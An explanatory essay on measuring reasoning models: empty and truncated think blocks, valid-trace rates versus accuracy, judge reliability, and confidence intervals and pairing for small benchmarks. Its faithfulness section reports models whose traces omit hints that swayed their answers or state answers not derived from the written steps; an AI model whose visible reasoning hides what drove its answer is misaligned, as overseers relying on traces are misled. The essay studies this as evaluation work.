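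A model that chooses when to reason can be more accurate without reasoning because it skips reasoning on easy questions, even if reasoning would help on every question. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a model that skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions and was more accurate when it skipped than when it reasoned. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had learned to pick the right mode, but a difference in question difficulty could produce the same gap.

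The effect of removing reasoning depends on the question's form as well as its difficulty. When Lei and colleagues told models with thinking off to give only the answer, the share of responses to yes/no questions that contained visible reasoning fell from 5.2% to 0.1%, and accuracy stayed near 85%. The same instruction lowered accuracy on open-ended math by 15 points, a loss that a yes/no benchmark would not show.

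More reasoning also fails to help on some hard tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people know and believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on the simpler sets, and long reasoning hurt performance on the complex ones. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models were more accurate on four of six benchmarks, but ordinary instruction-trained models beat them on the logic test LogiQA2. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains, many of them simple factual ones, in which thinking brings little or no benefit. Evaluators therefore need to test whether an empty block does harm on the kind of task the model will face.

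On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's responses with empty think blocks were right roughly 93% of the time, assuming its truncated responses scored zero, so losing the trace did little to reduce its accuracy there. The study's other tests were chemistry questions and short Python tasks. None of these tests shows whether the model could still solve an AIME problem.

Testing a model only on the subject it was trained on can also hide damage in other subjects. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* compared two ways of training Qwen3-8B on chemistry. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own predictions made with extra information, raised the chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 68.9%. But self-distillation lowered the materials science score from 59.0% to 36.0% and the physics score from 59.2% to 46.6%, while reinforcement learning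 slightly raised both. A team that tested only chemistry would have chosen self-distillation without seeing these losses, though the study doesn't tie them to missing traces.

### Uses that need a trace

Some users need the trace itself, however good the answers are. Twist and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check individual steps in samples of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K traces from before and after fine-tuning. They couldn't have done this for the fine-tuned model's chemistry responses, which had no traces. Developers also use traces to train other models, which is how Llama-R1-8B learned to reason. Software that reads a separate reasoning field will receive nothing from a model that leaves its think blocks empty.

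The explanation after an empty block can replace the trace for some of these purposes, such as letting a chemist spot a mistake. But it is usually much shorter and less likely to include attempts the model abandoned. Twist and colleagues caution, however, that even a valid trace may be wrong and may not have produced the answer.

A team that needs traces should require them and compare accuracy only among the models that meet this requirement. That would exclude the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest chemistry score, 54.1%. The version trained on GPT-5-mini's traces would qualify, since 99.2% of its responses contain a valid trace. It scored 50.8%, and the 3.3-point difference is well within the margin of error.

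## How can correct answers be measured separately from valid reasoning?

An evaluator can record two facts about every response: the state of its think block and whether its answer is right. Suppose there are N responses. Write n for the number in a given state and c for how many of those are right, with V, E, M and T standing for valid, empty, missing and truncated. The results then fit in one table:

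| State | Right | Wrong or unanswered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | c_V | n_V − c_V | n_V |
| Empty | c_E | n_E − c_E | n_E |
| Missing | c_M | n_M − c_M | n_M |
| Truncated | c_T | n_T − c_T | n_T |

The measures that Twist and colleagues use all come from this table:

VR = n_V / N, ER = n_E / N, MR = n_M / N, TR = n_T / N

Rpass@1 = c_V / n_V

VR, the valid reasoning rate, doesn't measure whether answers are correct, and Rpass@1 excludes responses without a valid trace, so neither means much alone. A model that produced valid traces in only 20 of 1,000 responses, with correct answers in 19 of those 20, would have an Rpass@1 of 95%. Twist and colleagues don't report Rpass@1 when 10 or fewer responses have a valid trace.

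If VR and Rpass@1 both fall after fine-tuning, the model produces a trace less often and is less accurate when it does. This happened to Llama-R1-8B on GSM8K after training without a think block. If VR falls but Rpass@1 holds steady or rises, the model produces a trace less often but is at least as accurate as before when it does. Twist and colleagues treat this second pattern as the signature of what they call reasoning-trace collapse.

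### Where Qwen3-8B lost its GSM8K points

Qwen3-8B shows that signature on GSM8K. After training on chemistry answers with empty think blocks, its VR fell from 98.4% to 60.2%, while its Rpass@1 rose from 96.8% to 98.4%. Its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 79.5%. The model may have lost those nearly 16 points because it stopped reasoning on many questions.

But VR fell for two reasons. After fine-tuning, 21.7% of the blocks were empty and 18.2% were truncated. The published percentages average two training runs of 256 questions each, and they match only one set of whole numbers:

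| State | Right | Wrong or unanswered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 303 | 5 | 308 |
| Empty | ? | ? | 111 |
| Missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated | ? | ? | 93 |
| All | 407 | 105 | 512 |

The empty and truncated responses together contain 104 right answers (407 − 303), but the published rates don't separate the two groups. If no truncated response was right, all 104 came from the 111 responses with empty blocks, which makes 93.7% of those responses right.

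In that case, the empty blocks did little harm. The valid and empty responses together had 407 correct answers out of 419 closed blocks (97.1%), compared with 244 out of 252 (96.8%) before fine-tuning. The model was as accurate as before when it closed the block, so truncation accounts for nearly all of the loss in accuracy.

Truncation caused most of the fall in accuracy, even if the model would have got some of the truncated questions wrong anyway. The original model missed 12 of the 256 questions, or 24 over two runs. If all 24 were among the 93 truncated responses, the other 69 were still to questions that the original model had got right, so truncation accounts for at least 13.5 points of the 15.8-point fall.

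This reanalysis is not in the study, and it assumes that truncated responses scored zero. If all 93 truncated responses had been marked correct, only 11 of the 111 empty-block responses would have been correct, and the conclusion would reverse. Twist and colleagues say that a truncated response has no separable final answer, but their grader accepted answers outside the requested box, so it could in principle have given credit for a number in an unfinished trace.

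Olmo-3-7B provides a check, because all its GSM8K responses were either valid or truncated. After training without a block, its VR was 44.9% and its Rpass@1 was 92.2%. Multiplying them gives

0.449 × 0.922 = 0.414,

and its overall accuracy was 41.4%. The valid responses account for the whole score, which leaves nothing for the truncated ones. The same multiplication reproduces Olmo's score after each of the other four kinds of training. Together, the five cases include almost 1,200 truncated responses, and there is no sign that any of them scored. The grader was the same one that marked Qwen3-8B's answers.

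A developer who saw only the 38-point fall in VR might try to get the model to fill its empty blocks, but this could add very little accuracy on these questions. Getting the model to close its truncated blocks would recover most of the loss. It is unclear whether a higher token cap would be enough, because Twist and colleagues separated overflows from early stops only for Olmo.

### Rpass@1 can rise when a model gets no better

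Rpass@1 scores each model only on the questions where it produced a valid trace. If those questions are easier than the rest, Rpass@1 overstates the model's accuracy.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right when it reasons. If it always produces a trace, its Rpass@1 is 65%. Now suppose that after fine-tuning it produces traces for only 40 easy questions and 10 hard ones. It gets 36 and 4 of them right, so its Rpass@1 rises to 80% even though its reasoning is as good as before.

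Something like this may have happened to Olmo-3-7B. Of its five fine-tuned versions, the one trained on GPT-5-mini's traces had the highest Rpass@1 and the lowest overall accuracy, on both tests:

| Test | Rpass@1, distilled version | Rpass@1, other four | pass@1, distilled version | pass@1, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 46.2% | 33.5–44.7% | 10.9% | 19.9–31.8% |
| GSM8K | 96.4% | 92.2–94.8% | 21.1% | 41.4–74.8% |

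The distilled version's leads in Rpass@1 are well within the margins of error, so they don't show that it reasoned better. But someone who ranked the five models on Rpass@1 alone would choose the one that left more than three-quarters of its blocks unclosed.

Twist and colleagues checked whether Qwen3-8B's high Rpass@1 on GSM8K came from a changing set of questions. In one training run, they tracked which questions had both a valid trace and a correct answer at each of the last five checkpoints. Over those checkpoints, VR fell from 65.2% to 60.5% and the number of such questions fell from 162 to 152. About 147 of the final 152 had been in the set at the first of the five, so a fairly fixed group of questions kept valid traces.

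That rules out the possibility that a steady average was hiding a lot of turnover. It doesn't show that the surviving questions were typical, since a group of easy questions could be just as stable. The check also started only after VR had dropped from 98.4% to 65.2%, so most of the questions that lost their traces had already dropped out.

On GSM8K, there is little room for distortion because the original model got nearly everything right. At the end of that run, 155 questions had a valid trace, and the fine-tuned model answered 152 of them correctly (98.1%). The original model missed 12 questions overall, so it must have answered between 143 and 155 of these correctly (92.3% to 100%). Accuracy on these questions therefore fell by at most two points and may have risen by almost six. The same calculation can't rule out a large distortion in chemistry, where the original model got most questions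 wrong.

### Comparing models on shared questions

A fairer comparison uses only the questions on which both models produced a valid trace. Anyone who has the individual responses can do this without rerunning either model. For the Qwen3-8B run above, at least 151 of the 155 questions would qualify, because the original model produced a valid trace on all but four of the 256.

Althoubi dealt with the same problem when measuring how often two wrong answers to a question agree. Wrong answers from Qwen3 models agreed more often when thinking was on than when it was off in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. But a question counts only if at least two of its eight answers are wrong, and thinking reduced the number of errors. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 qualifying questions with thinking on and 117 with it off, so the two agreement rates came from very different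 sets of questions.

Althoubi then kept only the questions that qualified in both modes. One comparison was dropped because it had only seven such questions, below the preset minimum of ten. The differences in the other nine comparisons were still in the same direction, and the median difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124. Selection therefore mattered little in this case, which the unmatched figures alone couldn't have shown.

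Matching can exclude most of the questions, since two models with a VR of 60% each might share as few as 20% of them. The shared questions are also ones that both models can finish, so the result may not apply to harder questions. It makes sense to also report the number of shared questions and each model's accuracy on all questions.

With several responses per question, an evaluator can compare responses from the same model to the same question. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* did this for features of the reasoning, such as whether the trace expresses doubt. Across eight language models and three benchmarks, responses that expressed doubt were 13.9 points less accurate than the others. The researchers then sampled eight responses to each of 250 MATH-500 problems from a small Qwen3 thinking model and compared responses to the same problem. The gap nearly disappeared, at +0.6 points.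 At least for that model, doubt seems to have been mostly a sign that the question was hard.

The same design would suit think blocks. If a model leaves its block empty in some of its eight attempts at a question and fills it in others, the difference in accuracy between the two groups can't come from the difficulty of the question. Questions where all eight blocks are empty, or all eight are filled, don't allow this comparison, so the design works best for models that leave the block empty only some of the time.

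### A valid trace can still be wrong or unused

VR only shows that a trace is present. Whether its steps are sound is a separate claim, and whether those steps produced the answer is another. Here are three possible traces for the bus question, all of which would count as valid if the answer after the block is 42:

```
OPEN 48 - 15 = 33, and 33 + 9 = 42. CLOSE
OPEN 48 - 9 = 39, and 39 + 15 = 42. CLOSE
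OPEN Let me work through this carefully. It comes to 42. CLOSE
```

The top trace is sound. The middle trace confuses passengers getting on with those getting off, and its arithmetic is correct until the last step, where 39 + 15 should be 54. The bottom trace contains no working to check. Even the sound trace may not have produced the answer, since the model might have answered 42 whatever it wrote.

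### Checking whether the steps are sound

Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check 100 of Qwen3-8B's valid GSM8K traces from before fine-tuning and 100 from after. For each step, the judge saw the problem and the earlier steps but not Qwen3-8B's final answer.

| Judgment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 92% |
| Incorrect | 2% | 5% |
| Uncertain | 4% | 3% |

A difference of two or three traces in 100 could easily be chance. The audit suggests that the surviving traces were still mostly sound, which fits their high Rpass@1. But the audit covers one model on easy problems, and it has the same selection problem as Rpass@1 because the judge could only check traces that existed.

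The audit's reliability also depends on the judge. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as judges on 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the solutions as numbered steps, and physicists and AI models had located the first error in each. The judges checked written-out solutions rather than think blocks, but the task is similar.

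When the judges were not given the correct answer, their balanced accuracy averaged 63.7%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of clean ones they passed. Guessing would give 50%. The judges identified the first wrong step in only 26.1% of the flawed solutions. The best judge, Claude Fable 5, missed about 27% of the flawed solutions and flagged about 4% of the clean ones.

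GSM8K is far easier to check than this physics, so GPT-5-mini may well have done better in the audit. Still, a 4% false alarm rate would produce about four "incorrect" verdicts in 100 sound traces, as many as the audit found. If the judge missed half the real errors and raised no false alarms, flagging 5% of traces would mean that 10% were unsound. Twist and colleagues would need a sample of traces labeled by people to know whether their figures are too high or too low.

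Giving a judge the correct answer raised average balanced accuracy in the physics test to 79.6%, but the extra detections came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the judge could find a problem by comparing two answers. Detection didn't improve, and may have got slightly worse, on the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 88.8% and found none of those 24 errors.

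Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges a false answer key. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the judges flagged such solutions at a rate 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key. When the key contradicted a clean solution, the rate was 58 points higher, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the judges blamed a step in the middle of the working. Judges can also face false keys in practice, since the researchers found wrong or physically defective reference answers for 16 of the 99 benchmark questions they reviewed closely.

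Twist and colleagues were right to hide the stated answer from their judge. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, by contrast, the judge was given the correct answer when it labeled the reasoning. Language models in that study were right 99.6% of the time when their confidence matched the strength of their reasoning and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. Some of that gap may arise because the judge could check each response against the correct answer.

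Different judge models in that study also agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa between 0.46 and 0.56 over all the labels (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the six labels that mattered most, GPT-4o agreed with a manual check 95.1% of the time. Human annotators also disagreed in a pilot for the physics study. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained it.

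### How often does a right answer come with unsound steps?

A program can replace the judge if the problems are artificial enough. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on word problems, using only sound reasoning traces. Because a program had generated the problems, another program could check every step of a model's reasoning, including whether the step used the right quantities.

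The training problems needed up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of the right answers came with an unsound trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. Just over half of those 750 traces were well formed and had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantity, or one that wasn't in the problem, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have passed them.

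The physics solutions suggest a lower rate of serious errors in large models. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (15.6%) contained an error. In most of these, the error was in a side remark, in an attempt that the model repaired or abandoned, or in a rough calculation where it did not affect the result. Only two had a flaw in the argument that supported the answer. One of them was for a question about whether a mute raises or lowers a particular frequency of a violin. The model argued that an amplitude goes down and answered "down", which was correct only because the frequency also goes down.

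The two studies differ in almost every respect, so we have no reason to expect one rate to hold generally. Puduppully and colleagues mainly found that the rate rose as problems got harder than those in training. Checking that a model's traces are sound on GSM8K therefore gives little assurance that they are sound on competition problems.

### Did the trace produce the answer?

Sometimes a reader can see that the answer didn't come from the visible working. Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count long strings of identical items in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong answer, using a language model to help classify them. In 434 traces (62%), the answer couldn't be derived from the trace. Some described a counting method without doing any counting, some named a number at the start and then "confirmed" it, and some contradicted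 the answer or broke off.

Some correct answers also lacked valid reasoning. Of 80 correct totals for strings longer than a model could usually count, 30 came with no actual count. One model stopped its tally at 93 and then answered 198, which was correct.

These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary reasoning tasks. Counting identical items is unusually hard to do in writing, because nothing ties a running total to a position in the string. Some of the 434 were truncated, which is a format failure, not a sign of hidden reasoning. Some services also return a summary instead of the original trace, so the missing steps may have been in text Dai and Fan never saw.

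Even if a trace leads to the answer, the model may not have used it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes that information can take from the question to the answer. It can pass through the trace, or it can go directly to the answer even though the model also writes a trace.

A common test adds a hint to the question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the trace never mentions it, the trace omits a factor that affected the answer. Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

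How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in less than 2%. An average over hint types could therefore vary widely with the mix of hints.

Researchers also dispute what the hint test measures. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. In their tests on multi-step reasoning questions, more than half of the traces flagged by the hint test counted as faithful under other measures for some models. This is a good reason not to read 25% as "three-quarters of the traces are fake". However, a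 reader who relies on the trace to find out why a model gave an answer would still have missed the hint.

Other tests change the trace. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, remove one sentence at a time and check whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' math traces had minimal effect on the answer. Removing half the steps barely hurt the models' performance.

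Removing a step may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used that step, because many traces repeat or double-check the same calculation. If the answer does change, the edit may only have disrupted the model's processing. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses interventions that should change the answer to a value known in advance. On the bus question, this would mean changing the 33 to 35. A model that adds 9 to the number in its trace should then answer 44, and any other wrong answer would be weaker evidence that it uses that number. The paper makes its changes to the model's internal state, which requires access to the weights.

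Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, also intervene inside the model. They remove internal concepts that the trace shares with the model's direct answer and measure how much the probability of that answer drops. They find that a close match between the trace's concepts and the answer's does not reliably show that those concepts drive the answer, so a trace that looks right still needs a causal test, even when its internal concepts match.

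The evidence so far suggests that faithfulness varies with the task. Reviewing earlier work, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to get the answer, but that models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was right about 94% of the time with an empty block, so a valid trace there is weak evidence that the trace was needed. A valid trace is much stronger evidence on AIME problems, where the original model lost more than half its accuracy with an empty block.

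But people may not be able to follow a trace even when the model needs it. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces in which they had scrambled the opening sentences, about a fifth of the text. On the hardest problems, it was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces and 17.7% for one that wrote no trace. The scrambled traces clearly helped the model, but none of them passed the step-by-step check.

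## How many questions and runs does a comparison need?

A benchmark has a limited set of questions, and another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for this. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting ranges should contain the model's true rate, which is its rate on an unlimited supply of such questions.

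The simplest interval uses the bell-shaped normal distribution:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N),

where p is the measured rate and N is the number of questions. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

This formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where think-block rates often lie. If p is 0, the margin is also 0, as if the test had proved that failures never happen. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of from p. Its two ends are

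[p + z²/(2N) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

Before fine-tuning, none of Qwen3-8B's 256 chemistry responses had an empty block. When p is 0, the upper end of the interval simplifies to z² / (N + z²) = 3.84 / 259.84 = 1.5%. The result is therefore consistent with a model that leaves up to about one block in 67 empty.

A model that scores 30% on one year's AIME has answered nine of the 30 problems correctly. The simple formula gives a margin of ±16.4 points, so the model's true accuracy could be as low as 13.6% or as high as 46.4%. The Wilson interval runs from 16.7% to 47.9%.

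Rpass@1 can be calculated from far fewer responses than there are questions in the test. After training on a teacher's traces, Olmo-3-7B had an Rpass@1 of 96.4% on GSM8K, but this was based on only about 56 responses from each of two training runs with different random seeds.

Twist and colleagues give this figure a margin of ±10.4 points. They calculated a 97.5% Wilson interval for each of the two seeds, then averaged the lower ends and the upper ends separately. Each interval has about a 2.5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one misses is at most about 5%, even though both seeds used the same questions. The 10.4 points is the distance from the measured value to the lower end, at about 86%. The upper end is only about three points above the measured value.

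### Planning the number of questions

To plan a comparison, an evaluator first has to choose the smallest gap worth detecting. Suppose the true scores are p₁ and p₂, and each model answers its own set of n questions once. The number of questions for each model is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real gap of this size four times out of five.

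Separating 90% accuracy from 95% takes about 430 questions per model. Separating 50% from 55% takes about 1,560, because scores near 50% are the noisiest. A one-point gap near 50% would take about 39,000 questions.

The same formula gives the smallest gap that a benchmark of a given size can detect with 80% power:

| Test | Questions | Scores around 50% | Scores around 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 34 points | – |
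| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 14 points | 8 points |
| Twist and colleagues' subsets | 256 | 12 points | 7 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 9 points | 5 points |
| GSM8K, full test | 1,319 | 5 points | 3 points |

On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 39 points lower with an empty think block than with reasoning. Thirty questions are enough to detect a gap that size, but a 10-point gain from a new training method would usually go undetected if each model answered each question once.

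### Pairing answers to the same questions

Two models usually answer the same questions, and the formula above ignores this. Suppose models A and B both answer 256 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 149 | 30 |
| A wrong | 14 | 63 |

Model A scores 69.9% and B scores 63.7%. The difference comes entirely from the 44 questions on which only one of them was right. With b = 30 and c = 14,

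difference = (b − c) / N = 16 / 256 = 6.3 points,

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = 1.96 × √43 / 256 = 5.0 points.

The paired interval runs from 1.2 to 11.3 points, so A is probably better. If the evaluator treated the scores as independent, the margin would be about ±8 points and the interval would include zero. Pairing narrows the interval because models tend to fail on the same hard questions, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference.

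McNemar's exact test gives a similar result without a normal approximation. Its p-value is the probability that 44 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 14, which is about 2.3%.

Pairing also narrows the margin in the MATH-500 experiment with a separate answer budget. One system alone was correct on 63 questions and the other alone on 31, which gives a 6.4-point lead. The margin on that lead is ±3.8 points when the scores are paired by question, compared with ±5.3 if they are treated as independent.

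Detecting an accuracy gap g between two models on the same questions requires n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g² questions, where d is the share that exactly one model answers correctly. A small pilot can estimate d. If d is 17%, as in the example, detecting a five-point gap takes about 530 questions. If each model answered a separate, independent set, distinguishing 65% from 70% accuracy would take about 1,370 questions per model.

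*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. Readers can't work these out from two accuracy figures.

The same calculation works for trace rates, with "valid trace" in place of "right". If 30 questions had a valid trace only before fine-tuning and 14 only after, VR fell by 6.3 ± 5.0 points.

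Pairing doesn't always narrow the margin. In one training run, Qwen3-8B's valid GSM8K traces fell from 252 to 155 out of 256, a drop of 37.9 points. Between 97 and 101 questions lost a valid trace, and at most four gained one. The margin on the drop is about six points with or without pairing. Nearly every question had a valid trace at the start, so there was almost no variation between questions for pairing to cancel.

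Twist and colleagues also checked Qwen3-8B on a second random set of 256 GSM8K questions, where VR fell by 34.0 points, compared with 38.3 on the original set. This 4.3-point difference is unsurprising with margins of about six points.

### Several responses to one question

When a model answers each of 50 questions five times, the 250 responses are not independent pieces of evidence. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 computer-use tasks. The model got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four, and on six tasks in none.

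That is a success rate of 87.2%. Treating all 250 attempts as independent gives a margin of ±4.1 points. The correct method is to average the five marks for each task and then treat the 50 averages as the data:

standard error = √(Σ(aᵢ − a)² / (n(n − 1))),

where aᵢ is the average for task i, a is the overall average and n is the number of tasks. This gives ±9.1 points. A single run with the same success rate would have given ±9.3, so the four extra runs added almost nothing to the precision.

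Extra runs are more useful when a model sometimes solves a question and sometimes fails it. Miller separates the two sources of noise:

variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n.

Here V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, W is the average noise within a question, and K is the number of responses per question. Increasing K reduces only the second term.

In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For a 30-question test, the 95% margins are then:

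| Responses per question | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±17.9 points |
| 4 | ±12.7 points |
| 10 | ±11.3 points |
| 64 | ±10.5 points |
| Unlimited | ±10.3 points |

Adding questions reduces both terms. Under the same assumptions, 2,000 responses give ±4.4 points if they are split across 200 questions with ten responses each, and ±2.2 points if they cover 2,000 questions with one response each.

Miller also calculates that, on 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. With the stated correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the relevant variance from 1/6 to 1/12. The corrected gaps are about 12.9 and 6.8 points, and no number of runs would bring the smallest detectable gap below 5.7.

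Always choosing the most probable next token removes the sampling noise within each question, but Miller advises against doing so for that reason alone, because it can change the score itself. In one hypothetical true/false test, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

A bootstrap can also produce an interval that accounts for repeated responses to the same question. It draws N questions at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the responses to each drawn question together, recomputes the score, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores forms the interval. A comparison should use the same drawn questions for both models in each round. The method also works for Rpass@1, because each round recounts the valid traces.

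Bahuguna resampled by problem in this way and found that increasing the number of problems from 47 to 198 roughly halved the width of the interval, as the square-root rule predicts.

Related questions should be grouped when the standard error is calculated, just as repeated responses are. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model's score was about three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent.

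### How much do scores vary between runs?

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds each. They report that accuracy varied between seeds by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points, and by up to 13 points on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

The paper describes the spread as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 can't be right for AIME. With 30 independent responses, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points, and none in the paper's AIME 2024 results is above 8.9. The larger figures are probably the gaps between a model's best and worst runs.

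The extra runs still changed the conclusions. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further training. Averaged over ten seeds, their three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, scored 37.0%. It also led by 8.0 points on AIME 2025, which is better evidence of a general improvement than more seeds on the 2024 problems would be.

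More recent studies mostly report less variation. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) repeated each test eight times and found standard deviations below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on GPQA and below 0.5 on larger benchmarks. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, ran each model three times per condition and found standard deviations from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi-k3.

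*DecoyCount* pools these results and treats any gap below 1.93 points between two single runs as a tie. That threshold is too low for Kimi-k3. In its noisiest condition, the same calculation gives 6.8 points, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by more than 1.93.

For coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study that ran six configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Even with 36 runs, we can't establish that a one-point gain would carry over to other tasks.

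Low variation between runs can make a comparison look more certain than it is. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran one model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points, but warns against using these deviations to compare models. All the runs used the same questions, so the deviations leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of questions.

Random choices in the analysis can also change its conclusions. Bahuguna rechecked three earlier conclusions about an estimation method under 20 random seeds. They held under 8, 14 and 14 of the seeds, and Bahuguna now marks all three as unsupported.

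### Which method suits a small test?

Miller recommends the simple normal formula, adjusted for pairing and related questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. That number comes from a calculation with an error, which gives 969 questions for a three-point gap when it should give about 730.

According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the normal formula for confidence intervals is fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions but unreliable below a few hundred. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large samples. In simulated tests with 100 questions and a known true accuracy, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small samples.

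They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates this with the results. The updated distribution is Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong), and its middle 95% forms the interval. The methods compare as follows, with the last row representing roughly one seed of Olmo-3-7B's valid traces:

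| Result | Simple formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 256 | 0.0–0.0% | 0.0–1.5% | 0.0–1.4% |
| 9 of 30 | 13.6–46.4% | 16.7–47.9% | 16.7–48.0% |
| 54 of 56 | 91.6–101.3% | 87.9–99.0% | 87.9–98.9% |

The choice between Wilson and Bayesian intervals hardly matters for a single rate, but it matters more for small paired tests and for related questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustments for these cases also gave intervals that were too narrow, and they recommend Bayesian models that include the pairing or grouping. McNemar's exact test is simpler for paired answers, but it gives a p-value instead of an interval.

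Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, also use a Bayesian method, but they apply the starting assumption to every question separately. If a model's average accuracy is a and it answers each question K times, their estimate is

(K × a + 1) / (K + 2).

With one response per question, the estimate turns a measured accuracy of 96.4% into 65.5%. With ten responses it gives 88.7%, and with 80, the number used in the paper's main experiments, 95.3%. The estimate ranks models in the same order as plain averages if every model gets the same number of responses, but it measures accuracy poorly when there are few responses per question. Its uncertainty also covers only new responses to the same questions.

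The method allows more than two outcomes, which helps in studies of think blocks. An evaluator could separate right answers with a valid trace, right answers without one, and wrong answers, then choose a weight for each.

Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner while two models' intervals overlap. This is generally stricter than testing the difference between the models. In the 256-question example, the separate intervals, 69.9% ± 5.6 and 63.7% ± 5.9, overlap by about 5 points, but the interval for the paired difference excludes zero. When two models answer the same questions, the paired difference is the better guide.

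### Correcting for many comparisons

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single comparison. Twist and colleagues trained four models in five ways and tested each on three subjects, giving 60 accuracy results. If training had no effect and each result were compared with its starting point, about three would look significant by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%. Including VR and the failure rates multiplies the number of comparisons.

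The Holm–Bonferroni method corrects for making several comparisons at once. It sorts the m comparisons by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / m, the next below 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on until one fails.

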